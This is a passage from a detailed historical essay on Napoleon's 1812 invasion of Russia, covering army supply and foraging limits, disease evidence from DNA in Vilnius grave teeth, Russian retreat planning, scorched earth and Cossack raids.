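Georg Kankrin, who became chief intendant of the Russian army and had to feed troops in the same country, published a rule in 1820 that linked an army's supply to population density. Under this rule, which Davie has revived, a corps of 30,000 men could live off its surroundings for a day or two if there were more than about 35 people per square kilometre. Clausewitz used almost the same density. He assumed that a corps spread over a square with 15 km sides, or 225 km², which would hold 8,000 people, and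 that fresh country could feed three or four times as many soldiers as inhabitants for several days.

Russia had 14 people per square kilometre in 1820, according to the figures Davie uses. An area of 225 km² therefore held 3,150 people, who could feed between 9,500 and 12,600 soldiers. Davie's *Supply Potential* gives 12,800 for Russia in a version of Kankrin's table, which is the same calculation with slightly different rounding. A corps of 30,000 men therefore had to spread over about 570 km², a square with sides of 24 km, and its foragers had to walk much further for each sack of flour.

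The problem was worse for a whole army. Clausewitz reckoned that a well-populated country could feed 150,000 men advancing on a 45 km front, with three corps side by side and more troops following behind. At 14 people per square kilometre, the same front could feed about 58,000. Napoleon's main force of 301,000 men would have needed a front of more than 230 km, which was too wide for him to fight the battle he wanted.

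These estimates are rough and, if anything, overstate how many men the land could feed. By the same rule, the 45-mile front near the Danube could have supported some 240,000 men in 1805, but the French still ran short there. An average for Russia also obscures regional differences. Kankrin called Russia proper "quite good", Lithuania better than Belorussia, and Belorussia very poor on the whole. He thought that all three needed magazines and that armies there must not be too large. The Grande Armée crossed the two poorer regions first, when it was largest.

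The Grande Armée also had more horses than usual. Davie estimates one horse for every seven men in a typical well-balanced force, and one for every four in the Grande Armée of 1812. At his daily rates of 2 kg per man and 20 kg per horse, a corps of 30,000 men then needs 210 tonnes a day instead of 146. Grass covered part of this in summer, but a horse eats at least 25 kg of it a day and cut grass spoils within two days, so men had to gather it constantly.

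Even where foragers found grain, they had to turn it into bread. John Lynn, a historian of early modern armies, argues that a region had only enough mills and ovens for its own people. Davie doubts this for the great trading countries, and notes that farmers ground much of their harvest in autumn and spring and stored it as flour. But in Lithuania in July there was little flour left to find. Napoleon ordered bakeries at every halting place, but Foord remarks that orders could achieve little without materials. Any bread the men got was bad, and the rye upset the stomachs of those used to wheat.

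### How foraging emptied the ranks

The requisitioning that worked in 1805 depended on officials staying at their posts and peasants bringing their carts to the appointed place. The leading troops in 1812 were hungry and in a hurry, and they took what they wanted. The peasants hid in the forests with their cattle, so the next division found neither food nor anyone to collect it. The retreating Russians had already eaten or destroyed part of the stores. The last units on each road found the least.

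The Bavarians, who marched behind Eugène's Italians, suffered especially heavy losses. Foord writes that they and the Württembergers lost half their strength before they saw an enemy. Disease killed many of them, so hunger alone cannot explain why they lost more men than other troops.

A soldier who went foraging had a good chance of losing his regiment. Clausewitz estimated that a day's march of 23 km took a unit eight to ten hours. If the nearest village with food was 10 km off the road, foragers had to walk another 20 km, which took four or five hours even at a good pace. They also had to search the houses and carry what they found back in the dark. The regiment left early the next morning, and men who returned late had to chase it on little sleep through country full of other foragers. Some gave up. A group of armed men could live better in a village than in the ranks, until Cossacks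 or peasants caught them.

Officers could not easily stop the plundering. The army officially forbade it, and Napoleon sometimes had offenders shot, but a colonel who kept his men in camp without bread was starving them. Foord writes that "hunger rather than greed" made the French soldier a marauder, but adds that years of war at other countries' expense had accustomed the whole army to robbery, from the commanders down. The habit was worst in regiments whose men had no interest in the war. Davout wrote in despair that he could do nothing with the 33rd Light Infantry, a Dutch regiment, and called it rabble. Spaniards and Portuguese, who were little better than prisoners in French uniform, supplied more than their share of deserters and pillagers.

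The army lost men through foraging even where it found food, though it is unclear from the strength returns how many of the stragglers had left to look for food.

### Was the planning at fault?

Writers since Clausewitz have accused Napoleon of neglecting supply. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume of conference papers, makes a mild version of the charge, saying that he made some effort to improve the supply system but was above all an improviser, and that large baggage trains did not suit a strategy of rapid movement.

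In *Supplying War*, Van Creveld (2004) credits Napoleon with careful preparations for a short war, but denies that better ones could have fed the army at Moscow. Jelineo reports his main calculation, that if only a third of the army reached the city, it would need 18,000 tons of supplies, twice what the train could carry. Jelineo describes this as a daily need, which cannot be right, since it comes to 80 kg a man. The figure makes sense as the amount that had to be on the road at any one time. A third of Jelineo's 675,000 men is 225,000, and they would eat about 270 tonnes a day. A wagon making 25 km a day needs 72 days to go from Kovno to Moscow and back. To deliver 270 tonnes every day, the army would have had to keep about 19,000 tonnes of loads moving, not counting feed for the horses.

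Jelineo agrees that Napoleon understood the limits of his system. He thinks Napoleon regarded Vitebsk as the furthest point at which it could support him. That distance is close to the 469 km given by the simple formula, though partly by luck. He blames ambition for the decision to go further. He also blames the troops' poor discipline, because their pillaging ruined any chance of orderly requisition.

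Other historians find more fault with the planning. Nathan Jennings, in Wavell Room's *Failing at Echelon*, follows David Chandler's history of Napoleon's campaigns. Chandler argued that the French staff underestimated what men and horses would eat, overestimated the grain and cattle they could requisition, and failed to foresee how slowly wagons would move on long, muddy and broken roads. The Swiss theorist Jomini, who served under Napoleon, complained that the emperor had applied his method on too large a scale and in countries where it was impractical.

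The timing of the hunger helps to decide between these views. The army was starving in the first half of July, when most of it was within 200 km of Kovno and there was food for 400,000 men at Danzig. Distance alone cannot explain this, because wagons on tolerable roads could still have delivered more than half their load. Heavy wagons, tired horses, rain and a pace that no convoy could match caused most of this early shortage, and plunder made it worse. Chandler's criticism of the staff therefore looks justified for the first month, as does the complaint about discipline. Past Vitebsk, van Creveld's argument is much stronger. Better discipline would have spared some horses and kept more peasants at home, but it could not have made the region more populous or the road shorter.

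Napoleon might have done better with a slower advance or a smaller army. Wellington was feeding 50,000 men on the border of Portugal and Spain from a chain of magazines 65 km apart. Bullock carts making 6 km a day filled the magazines, and mules carried the food from there to the troops. The French under Marshal Masséna had tried to live by requisition in the same region in 1810 and starved. But advancing at the speed of bullock carts would have given the Russian armies time to unite.

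The French general Henri Bonnal thought that Napoleon would have achieved more with 250,000 well-supplied French and Polish troops in his first line, and Foord takes the idea seriously. A force of that size would have needed far fewer wagons and would probably have kept better discipline. But by Clausewitz's rule, it would still have had to spread over some 190 km to live off the country at Russia's population density.

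## How much did disease do?

Some French regiments had typhus before the invasion began. *Paratyphoid Fever and Relapsing Fever in 1812 Napoleon's Devastated Army* (Barbieri et al., 2025) cites a medical dissertation on an outbreak at Auxerre, in Burgundy, in the winter of 1811–12. The corps marched across Germany and Poland that spring and will have left sick men in hospitals along the road. Some of these men may still have counted towards the army's strength at the Niemen, which is another reason to treat the starting figure of 301,000 with caution.

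The number of sick rose quickly after the crossing, but there seems to be no reliable total for the men in hospital during the first two months. By Clausewitz's figures, about 95,000 sick and stragglers were missing from the main force by 15 August. Because this includes stragglers, it is an upper limit for the sick who had left the ranks, but it leaves out men who were ill and still marching. The American bacteriologist Hans Zinsser, in his 1935 book *Rats, Lice and History*, put the sick at more than 80,000 by the end of July. If he meant the whole first line of 449,000, nearly one man in five was ill within five weeks. This is plausible for an army with dysentery, but the number is round and probably reliable only as an order of magnitude. Hospital registers would not give a full count either, because many of the sick never reached a hospital.

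### Dirty water and lice

A corps of 30,000 men produces very roughly five tonnes of excrement a day, and its horses add about a hundred tonnes of dung. In the summer heat the troops drank from whatever ponds and village wells they found, and rain washed filth from the camps into them. The bacteria that cause dysentery and paratyphoid fever (an illness much like typhoid) spread through food and water contaminated with faeces. Regiments at the back of a column therefore got dirtier water as well as less food. The long halts at Vilna and Vitebsk probably spread these infections, since thousands of men shared the same ground and wells for two weeks or more.

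Hunger made disease worse. Men without bread ate unripe rye or nothing but fresh beef, which could give them diarrhoea even without an infection. Those who caught an infection had less strength to survive it.

Typhus spreads through body lice, which live in the seams of clothing and feed on blood. A louse that bites a typhus patient takes in the bacteria and later passes them in its droppings, which the next person it bites scratches into his skin. *Head lice as vectors of pathogenic microorganisms* (Feldmeier, 2023) describes an experiment in which head lice that fed on an infected rabbit were passing infective typhus bacteria six days later. Body lice also carry trench fever and one form of relapsing fever, in which the fever goes away and returns several days later.

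Soldiers on the march could rarely wash or change their clothes, and in bad weather they slept packed together, so cold helped lice spread. Louse-borne disease was probably a smaller problem in July than in November and December, when men wore everything they had and crowded into the few huts still standing. Van der Kuyl (2022), in *Historic and Prehistoric Epidemics*, notes that military camps bring together soldiers of different backgrounds. In an army as mixed as Napoleon's, a regiment could easily be exposed to infections its own recruits had never had.

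### What the doctors recorded

The fullest medical account is by Joseph Romain Louis de Kirckhoff, a doctor with the army, who published his *Histoire des maladies observées à la grande armée française* in Antwerp in 1836. He listed typhus, diarrhoea, dysentery, fevers, pneumonia and jaundice. According to *What destroyed Napoleon's army?* (Vernimmen, 2025), he called the hospitals "cesspools of misery and infection" and blamed the illnesses on filthy clothes, bad food, exhaustion and overcrowding. He also noticed that many people in the town of Lyozna fell ill after the army arrived. Lyozna lies between Vitebsk and Smolensk, where part of the army rested in early August, so he was probably describing the advance.

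Kirckhoff also thought that salted beets caused the diarrhoea by irritating the soldiers' guts. Between Orsha and Vilna the soldiers found large barrels of them in almost every house, and they ate the beets and drank the juice when they were thirsty. Barbieri told Vernimmen that the soldiers' lack of hygiene was at least as likely a cause.

Dominique Jean Larrey, the army's chief surgeon, made similar observations about the illnesses. His memoirs also describe young soldiers who collapsed and died on the march after drinking the local spirits, so an exhausted conscript could die suddenly without any infection. Johanet (2026), in *Typhus*, reports that Larrey, his predecessor Percy and the army's chief physician Desgenettes pressed supply officials to house the troops suitably, but that the army rarely took such preventive measures.

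Most doctors of the time believed that disease arose from filth and spread through foul air. Their advice to reduce crowding and clean the hospitals was good, but their theory was wrong and gave them no particular reason to kill the lice. The French bacteriologist Charles Nicolle did not establish the link between lice and typhus until 1909.

Their diagnoses are much less reliable than their descriptions. Johanet writes that people have long blamed wartime fevers on typhus because it was the convenient answer. Typhus, typhoid and paratyphoid fever can all cause high fever, headache and a rash, and Barbieri and colleagues think no doctor today could tell them apart from the symptoms and survivors' accounts alone. Jaundice could come from relapsing fever or from several infections of the liver. Kirckhoff's list is good evidence that the army had many diseases at once, but it cannot show which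 bacteria caused them.

### Teeth from a grave in Vilnius

In late 2001, builders working on the site of a former Soviet barracks in the northern suburbs of Vilnius found a mass grave of soldiers who had died in December 1812, at the end of the retreat. Archaeologists uncovered 717 skeletons in the first area they studied, seven to the square metre, and estimated that the whole site held 2,000 to 3,000. Buttons and scraps of uniform came from 40 regiments.

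Teeth are useful because blood flows through their soft inner pulp, which the hard outer layers protect. If bacteria were in a man's blood when he died, some of their DNA may survive in the pulp.

Raoult, Dutour and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence for Louse-Transmitted Diseases in Soldiers of Napoleon's Grand Army in Vilnius*, tested 72 teeth from 35 of the skeletons. They used PCR, which makes millions of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, so they had to decide beforehand which diseases to look for. To avoid contamination from earlier work, they used test sequences never before used in their laboratory. They also tested teeth from an 18th-century French graveyard with no sign of an epidemic, which were negative.

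Researchers found DNA of the typhus bacterium in four teeth from three men, and DNA of the trench fever bacterium in ten teeth from seven other men. A test for a second gene confirmed the result for each of the ten men. They also sifted two kilograms of earth from the grave and recovered pieces of five body lice, three of which contained trench fever DNA.

Raoult and colleagues concluded that louse-borne diseases had affected nearly a third of the soldiers buried in Vilnius. They found these diseases in 10 of the 35 men they sampled, or 29%. If those 35 were a random sample of the grave, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 46%, and the share with typhus from about 2% to 23%.

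In *Current Biology* in October 2025, Barbieri and colleagues reported on one tooth from each of 13 soldiers in the same grave. They took so few because they wanted to preserve the skeletons and needed teeth in the best condition, according to Scientific American's *Napoleon's Defeat in Russia Was Aided by Two Surprising Deadly Diseases*. They read about 20 million DNA fragments from each tooth, whatever their origin, rather than copying chosen stretches. They compared the fragments with known microbial genomes and searched the matches for 185 species of bacteria that cause disease in people. Fourteen candidates passed a first threshold, and two also passed closer checks.

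One of these was *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, which causes paratyphoid fever. Its DNA turned up in four men, with between 34 and 968 distinct fragments in each, and even the best sample covered less than 1% of the bacterium's genome. There were too few fragments to check for the chemical damage that normally marks old DNA, but in all four men they fitted the Paratyphi C branch of the *Salmonella* family tree.

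The other was *Borrelia recurrentis*, the cause of louse-borne relapsing fever. One man's tooth yielded 4,062 fragments of its DNA, with the damage expected in old DNA. His strain was closest to Iron Age and medieval strains from England, so modern contamination is unlikely. A second man, who also had paratyphoid, is a doubtful case because only about 20 of his 322 fragments passed the strictest check. The new work found no reliable trace of typhus or trench fever.

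| | Raoult and colleagues, 2006 | Barbieri and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 35 | 13 |
| Teeth | 72 | 13 |
| Typhus | 3 men (4 teeth) | none |
| Trench fever | 7 men (10 teeth) | none |
| Relapsing fever | none | 1 man, possibly 2 |
| Paratyphoid C | not tested | 4 men |

### Why the new results do not rule out typhus

The two groups tested teeth from different men. In the 2006 study, one tooth in 18 contained typhus DNA. If a second group drew 13 teeth at random from the same grave and used an equally sensitive method, it would still find no typhus nearly half the time and no trench fever about one time in seven.

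The 2025 method was probably less sensitive to these infections. PCR can detect a tiny amount of the DNA it targets, while sequencing everything in a tooth mostly returns whatever is most plentiful, often DNA from soil bacteria. *Evidence of a Louse-Borne Outbreak Involving Typhus in Douai, 1710-1712* (Nguyen-Hieu, Aboudharam and colleagues, 2010), from the same research group as the 2006 study, shows how much the method matters. The study examined a grave from a besieged town in northern France. A fast screening test on 40 teeth found one case of trench fever and no typhus. The more sensitive kind of PCR used at Vilnius then found typhus DNA in 6 of 55 teeth, each from a different man. However, no tooth was positive in more than one test, so this evidence is weaker than that from Vilnius.

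Barbieri and colleagues have a reasonable objection to the 2006 work. Ancient DNA usually survives in pieces shorter than about 100 letters, and their own fragments averaged around 50. They point out that the older tests for trench fever copied stretches of 192 and 429 letters, which is suspiciously long. The same doubt applies to the typhus tests, which began with stretches of 246 and 279 letters. But in a plain-language commentary on their paper, they accept that the 2006 sequences match the intended bacteria better than any other organism in the databases, and that the older findings remain valid if treated with some caution.

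The 2006 results are also weak evidence against the newer ones. Raoult and colleagues did not test for paratyphoid fever, and they tested only one soldier for typhoid. They found no relapsing fever in 35 soldiers, but a disease present in one or two men out of 13 could be absent from another 35 by chance, or its traces could be too faint for the test to detect.

Rimantas Jankauskas, who worked on the 2006 study, told Vernimmen that the new findings do not rule out typhus as a major cause of death. Nicolás Rascovan, who led the 2025 study, said much the same, and admitted that his group had chosen the samples because it expected to find typhus.

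Paratyphoid is also a credible addition to the list of diseases that struck the army. Van der Kuyl describes a grave from the 1652 siege of Barcelona, where a chronicle recorded a pestilence that historians had taken for plague. One of the dead had Paratyphi C.

### Why nobody can say how many died of which disease

The two studies together cover 48 men out of an army that lost hundreds of thousands. The larger problem is that everyone in the grave had lived until December and reached Vilna, while most of the main force had disappeared before Moscow. Some of the dead may have belonged to units that never went to Moscow. Their infections are therefore weak evidence of which diseases filled the hospitals in July.

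Tooth pulp also preserves traces of some diseases much better than others. It holds bacteria that circulate in the blood, such as those that cause typhus and paratyphoid. The bacteria that cause dysentery mostly stay in the gut, so a man could die of dysentery and leave no trace of it in his teeth. Dysentery and diarrhoea were probably the most common illnesses on the march into Russia.

Evidence that a soldier had an infection does not prove that it killed him. Trench fever makes soldiers unfit for duty but rarely kills them. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that the first description of the disease, in 1915, reported no deaths. According to *Five millennia of Bartonella quintana bacteraemia*, researchers have also found its DNA alongside that of deadlier bacteria, so it may have been a second infection in some men. Raoult and colleagues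 argue that typhus very likely killed the men who had it. That is a fair assumption in an ordinary epidemic, but less safe for men who were also starving and freezing.

The army's records reveal little about how much disease contributed to the losses. Rose (1913) writes in the medical history *Napoleon's Campaign in Russia Anno 1812* that the regimental lists recorded most of the lost only as "Disappeared during the Retreat". That cannot be literally true, since so many men were lost before the retreat began, but it shows how little the clerks knew about what had happened to them.

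Johanet writes that historians disagree about the total deaths in the Napoleonic Wars but accept that disease killed more men than combat. The French army kept better records in the Crimean War of the 1850s, when disease caused roughly 75,000 of its 95,000 deaths. Disease was probably also the largest cause of wastage on the advance into Russia before Smolensk, because there was no frost and few men can have starved to death outright in seven weeks. On the retreat, hunger, cold and infection affected the same men at the same time, so any division of the deaths among them would be a guess.

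Disease also killed civilians, whom army records did not count. Kirckhoff wrote that in January and February 1813 the survivors brought "panic and death" wherever they passed, because the inhabitants who had to house and feed them caught their infections.

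## Did the Russians plan to retreat, and did burning the land matter?

The Russian armies retreated about 900 km between June and September 1812 and fought only one general battle on the way. The retreat saved them from a much stronger enemy and drew the Grande Armée deeper into a country that could not feed it. Historians still disagree about how far Alexander and his generals intended this.

### The camp at Drissa

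Alexander began the war with a plan by Karl von Phull, a Prussian general who had entered Russian service after Prussia's defeat in 1806. Clausewitz, who was his adjutant, thought him honest, clever and quite impractical. Phull had learned no Russian in six years. He had no staff and received no reports, and when he wrote about the army's commanders, he sometimes had to identify them by where their troops stood because he did not know their names.

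Phull wanted Barclay's First Army to withdraw to a fortified camp at Drissa, on the river Dvina, while Bagration's Second Army attacked the French from the flank and rear. Bektineev writes in *Стратегические планы российского командования 1811–1812 гг. и первый этап Отечественной войны*, a Russian-language study of the plans, that Phull's models were Frederick the Great's camp at Bunzelwitz in 1761 and Wellington's fortified lines at Torres Vedras, which protected Lisbon in 1810. Phull expected 230,000 Russians to face about 240,000 invaders, but Napoleon's first line alone was nearly twice that size.

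Clausewitz inspected the camp in the last week of June. It lay 30 km from the road to St Petersburg and 180 km from the road to Moscow, so it blocked neither. The Dvina curved behind it, but men could wade across. The far bank had no fortifications, and the army's flour lay there in sacks under sheds without walls. None of the seven planned bridges was ready. Phull meant to leave 50,000 men in the trenches and use another 70,000 against any French force that crossed the river. When Clausewitz asked whether the army would retreat from there towards Moscow or St Petersburg, Phull said it would depend on circumstances. Clausewitz believed an attack from behind would have forced the whole army to surrender.

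The First Army reached Drissa around 10 July with about 100,000 men, a sixth fewer than Alexander had expected. Michaud, an engineer officer from Sardinia, openly criticized the camp there. On 13 July a council of war agreed with him. Only Phull dissented, and the army left the next day. Alexander gave up the idea of commanding in person, left Barclay in charge and went to Moscow and St Petersburg to raise more men.

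### Two armies trying to meet

Bagration never made the attack that Phull had planned for him, which Clausewitz thought would have destroyed his army of about 45,000 men. Davout occupied Minsk on 8 July and cut the direct road to Barclay, so Bagration swung south through Slutsk and Bobruisk. On 23 July he tried to force his way north near Mogilev, and Davout stopped him again.

Barclay had meanwhile marched to Vitebsk to meet Bagration. By Bektineev's account he intended to fight Napoleon there, partly because the retreat had made his officers and men discontented. He sent a corps forward to gain time, and it held up the French on 25 and 26 July while he chose his ground. On the 27th he learned that Bagration could not get through Mogilev and was making for Smolensk. Barclay cancelled the battle and left that night, covered by a rearguard. Napoleon entered Vitebsk the next morning, found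 the Russians gone and lost track of them for two days.

If Bagration had broken through at Mogilev, Napoleon might well have had his decisive battle in July, while his army was still much larger than the Russians'. The two Russian armies finally joined at Smolensk on 3 August, with about 120,000 men between them.

### Barclay, Kutuzov and Moscow

Few Russian soldiers had ever seen their army give up so much ground. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, quotes a contemporary who recalled that the victories of the previous century had made the word "retreat" reprehensible. Barclay was easy to blame. He came from a Baltic family of Scottish descent, his critics called him a German, and officers made a Russian pun on his name that meant roughly "all talk and nothing more". In *Barclay's War*, a London Review of Books review of a biography of Barclay, David Chandler describes him as dour,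 cautious and thoroughly professional, with none of Bagration's dash.

The two commanders also disliked each other. Bagration had agreed at Smolensk to serve under Barclay, but he kept writing angry letters to people close to the Tsar. Under pressure from the other generals, Barclay began an offensive west of Smolensk in the second week of August, then broke it off because he feared for his flank. Napoleon crossed the Dnieper and nearly reached Smolensk behind Barclay's army. After two days of fighting, Barclay abandoned the city on the night of 17 August, and several senior generals protested to his face.

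On 20 August Alexander gave the chief command to Kutuzov, who still carried some of the blame for the defeat at Austerlitz. Alexander detested him, according to Chandler. Kutuzov joined the army on the 29th. Barclay had just chosen another position and was preparing to fight, but Kutuzov retreated for several more days before he made a stand at Borodino.

Kutuzov had written to Fyodor Rostopchin, the governor of Moscow, that the loss of the city would mean the loss of Russia. On 13 September, six days after Borodino, he called his generals to a peasant's hut at Fili, just west of Moscow. General Bennigsen had picked a battlefield there that was cut by ravines and had the river and the city behind it. He wanted to attack. Barclay answered that the ground was bad and that Russia could survive without Moscow as long as it had an army. The generals were divided. Kutuzov ended the discussion and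 ordered the army to march through the city and out the other side.

### What Alexander and Barclay had planned

Clausewitz wrote that the campaign "worked out its own form". He granted that Alexander and Phull were right to plan to begin their real resistance in the interior, where they could gain time and reinforcements, but they had a much shorter retreat in mind. He wrote that a scheme that works over 100 German miles (about 750 km) may be worthless over 30. The Russian army gained only some 10,000 men on the way to Drissa, and he thought that so short an advance would hardly weaken the French. He probably underestimated the French losses, since sickness and straggling had already halted much of Napoleon's army by 10 July.

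The British historian Dominic Lieven disagrees. In *War and Peace*, a lecture based on his book *Russia against Napoleon*, Lieven (2012) attributes the victory above all to a more realistic strategy than Napoleon's. According to David Bell's summary of the book in The New Republic, *Was Tolstoy Right?*, by 1810 the Tsar and his advisers expected an invasion and understood that Napoleon would want a few quick, large battles. They therefore planned a "deep retreat" to exhaust him, followed by a counter-attack into Europe. Lieven quotes an 1812 memorandum by Pyotr Chuikevich, an intelligence officer in Barclay's ministry, that called for "a war exactly contrary to what the enemy wants". According to Salon (2010), Russian agents in Paris had reported Napoleon's wish for a quick victory, and Alexander and Barclay prepared for a defensive war of at least two years.

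Several documents from before the invasion support this view. In January 1811 Count d'Allonville, a French émigré, advised Alexander to avoid general battles, retreat into the interior and fill the country behind the enemy with Cossacks, who would attack detachments sent out for food. After four or five summer months of this, he wrote, the long nights and the cold would favour the Russians. Bektineev reports that Barclay liked the paper because it matched his own ideas. Alexander told Caulaincourt, the French ambassador, in 1811 that he would rather withdraw to Kamchatka than sign a bad peace. Early in 1812 he told the King of Prussia, through Colonel Knesebeck, that he would not make peace even if he found himself in Kazan, some 700 km east of Moscow.

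However, these documents were only a small part of what the Russians wrote. Lukashevich, in *Российские планы ведения войны на западе (февраль 1810—июнь 1812 г.)*, has counted more than 40 papers on how to fight the war and shows that the planners went back and forth between attack and defence:

| Period | Main plan under discussion |
|---|---|
| February–December 1810 | General approaches, including Barclay's proposals for defending the western border |
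| December 1810–April 1811 | An attack on the Duchy of Warsaw |
| June 1811 | Phull's retreat to a fortified camp |
| September–October 1811 | An attack on the Duchy together with Prussia |
| Early 1812 | A pre-emptive strike against the Duchy and Prussia |

On 22 February 1812, at about the time of Knesebeck's visit, Barclay sent one of his corps commanders a sealed packet to open when he crossed the Niemen into Prussia. So the men who talked about retreating to Kazan were also ready to invade their neighbours. Some of those who advised retreat wanted to attack first. D'Allonville, as Lukashevich quotes him, wanted the Russians to seize the Duchy of Warsaw, advance as far as the Oder, and only then fall back towards Moscow.

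The offensive plans made much less sense after Prussia signed an alliance with France on 24 February. Bektineev, citing the Russian historian Bezotosny, writes that by the spring Alexander had settled on a long war, in which 1812 would be the first stage and the armies would carry the fighting into Europe in 1813 and 1814. But Bektineev concludes that after the army left Drissa it retreated with practically no plan, and that a new one appeared only after Borodino.

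Clausewitz is a good witness to the confusion of June and July but a much weaker one to the earlier planning. According to Lukashevich, only about half a dozen people had access to the secret plans, and Bagration, who commanded an army, was not one of them. Clausewitz had come to Vilna shortly before the invasion and knew mostly what Phull knew. But he reports that Count Lieven, the Russian minister in Berlin, had told the Tsar that the first pistol shot should be fired at Smolensk. Clausewitz passed this on to Phull, who dismissed it as an exaggeration. So even by Clausewitz's account, the idea of a much longer retreat had reached Alexander by early July.

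Bell finds Lieven's argument persuasive but says Lieven's account of the whole war is nearly as one-sided as the Western ones he criticises, because Lieven rarely uses French sources. The Hoover Institution has published the opposite view, that the Russian army did not intend to retreat in June 1812 and did so because the French forced it to.

The evidence best fits a planned retreat that went further than intended. Alexander and Barclay decided before the war to give up territory, avoid battle on bad terms and refuse to make peace. They seem to have expected to stop Napoleon somewhere near the Dvina and the Dnieper, perhaps 500 km short of Moscow. Nobody appears to have planned to abandon Moscow, and the army had few stores on the road there from Smolensk, which would be strange if its leaders had meant to retreat that way. Barclay prepared to fight at Vitebsk and again in late August. He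 and Kutuzov retreated each time because they were too weak, but a government that had not already accepted a long war might have made peace after Smolensk. The Russian historian Bogdanovich took a similar view in 1859, that the Russians had a plan but did not carry it out.

### What the Russians burned

Scorched earth means destroying or removing food, fodder and shelter so that an invader cannot use them. A HistoryNet review of Lieven's book says that the Russians burned their own fields and villages, and that this was one cause of the French army's starvation. What they destroyed varied considerably by province.

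In Lithuania and Belorussia, the Russian army mainly burned its own magazines and the bridges behind it. Napoleon mentioned the burned magazines in his bulletins of 30 June, 6 July and 16 July. The bulletins were propaganda, but he had little reason to invent the loss of food his troops needed. The Russians did much less damage to the fields, because the rye was still green and green rye does not burn well. They also had no time to empty the villages. Where the French moved fast enough, they took the stores intact. Davout captured a large magazine at Minsk, which the French used until November.

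The destruction was more thorough east of Smolensk, where the inhabitants were Russian and many fled with the army. Peasants drove their cattle into the forests and hid or burned their grain and hay, and officials left with whatever they could move. Much of Vyazma and Gzhatsk burned as the French arrived. It is often impossible to tell who started a particular fire. French shells set parts of Smolensk alight, and Russian troops burned more as they left. Elsewhere, Cossacks, townspeople or careless French looters could have been responsible. Promyslov notes in *Отступление Великой армии от Москвы до Смоленска в письмах ее солдат* that even Moscow still held a good deal of food after its great fire.

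The land could not have fed the main force even if nobody had burned anything. The region was so thinly populated that, on a front narrow enough for a battle, it could support only about a third of the men Napoleon still had at Smolensk. About 120,000 Russians had also marched ahead of him along much the same road, with first choice of the supplies. Clausewitz explained in *On War* that a retreating army eats what it finds and collects stores as it goes, while its pursuer must bring nearly everything along behind it.

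The timing of the losses also suggests that burning the land did not cause most of them. Before Smolensk, and before the worst of the destruction, the main force lost about 1,800 men a day to wastage, or 0.6% of those who had crossed the Niemen. Between Smolensk and Borodino it lost roughly 900 a day, or 0.5% of those present at Smolensk. Burning did not cause a sudden rise in losses, but it may have kept the rate from falling further, since the army was smaller by then, the weather was drier, and many of the weakest men had already gone.

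Wellington's use of scorched earth in Portugal may have given the policy a better reputation than it earned in Russia in the summer of 1812. In 1810 he ordered the inhabitants to leave and destroy what they could not carry, and then stopped Marshal Masséna's 61,000 men in front of Torres Vedras. The French stayed in the stripped country until the following March and lost more than 20,000 men, mostly to hunger and disease. As many as 50,000 Portuguese peasants may also have starved. Masséna's men had to stay in one region and gradually used up the grain hidden there, whereas Napoleon's army reached new villages every day, at least until it stopped in Moscow.

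Burning did more harm where it destroyed supplies that foragers could not easily replace, such as the flour in the magazines and the hay that horses needed once the grass stopped growing. The loss of houses and barns hardly affected troops who could sleep in the open in August, but it mattered a great deal to the men who came back along the same road in November.

### Cossacks, peasants and foragers

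Clausewitz estimated that the Russian armies never had more than 20,000 Cossacks. They rarely attacked formed infantry, which could drive them off easily. They stayed near the edges of the French columns and caught foragers, stragglers, messengers and the drivers of broken-down wagons. They also screened the Russian rearguard, which helps to explain how Napoleon could lose track of a Russian army of tens of thousands near Vitebsk. The French cavalry should have chased the Cossacks away, but it was losing too many horses.

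Shortly before Borodino, Denis Davydov, a lieutenant-colonel of hussars, persuaded Bagration to let him take a small party behind the French lines. He received about 130 men. By his own account, villagers at first shot at his men, mistaking their uniforms for French ones, so he put on a peasant's coat and grew a beard. He captured supply wagons, freed Russian prisoners and added them to his band, and gave French muskets to peasants. While Napoleon was in Moscow, Kutuzov sent out more such detachments, which worked along all the roads to the city.

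At first, some serfs in Belorussia rose against their landlords in the hope that Napoleon would free them, but he sent troops to put them down. Plunder then turned many villages against the French. Around Smolensk and Moscow, peasants formed armed bands, posted lookouts in church towers and killed small parties of foragers, often with great cruelty. It is hard to tell how much they achieved on their own, because officers wrote most of the accounts. Geoffrey Hosking, reviewing Lieven in the London Review of Books, accepts that this resistance would have remained scattered and ineffective without the leadership of the state and the army.

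The threat of attack reduced the food the French could gather even on days when nobody attacked them. Suppose a corps sends out 1,000 foragers. In groups of 20, they can search 50 villages in a day. If Cossacks are nearby, a group that small may not come back, so the corps sends two columns of 500, which may search only half a dozen villages between them. Large columns also moved slowly and raised dust, which gave peasants time to hide their cattle and grain. The escort needed supplies too. At 10 kg of dry fodder per horse per day, the horses of 300 cavalrymen ate six tonnes on a two-day expedition, the load of four standard supply wagons.

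The problem grew while the army was in Moscow, because the foragers soon emptied the nearest villages and had to go further each week. By October some expeditions needed infantry, cavalry and guns, and they still came back with less than the horses ate. Couriers and convoys on the road to Smolensk also needed escorts, which took more men from an army already short of guards. Russian archives still hold letters from French soldiers that raiders took from the post.

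Russian commanders reported prisoners by the hundred in these weeks, and they had good reason to exaggerate. The effect on stragglers is more certain. Many stragglers caught up with their regiments whenever the army halted, but a hungry man who got lost near a hostile village or met a Cossack patrol could not.

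## Why did Napoleon go on to Moscow and wait there?

Napoleon's plan for a short war depended on an early battle, which the Russians avoided by retreating. Each time they got away, he had to choose between stopping without a victory and marching further with fewer men.

*With Napoleon In Russia*, the memoirs of Armand de Caulaincourt, gives a close view of how Napoleon made these choices. Caulaincourt had been ambassador in St Petersburg until 1811 and rode beside the emperor as his Master of the Horse. He had opposed the war, and his memoirs often present him as having been right. But he took notes at the time, according to the Hoover Institution, and he also reports what Napoleon said in his own defence.

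### The battles that did not happen

Just before the army crossed the Niemen, Napoleon asked Caulaincourt whether the Russians would give up Vilna without a fight. Caulaincourt answered that he expected no pitched battle, because the Russians had enough room to draw the French far from their base and make them divide their forces. Napoleon replied that Russia would sue for peace within two months.

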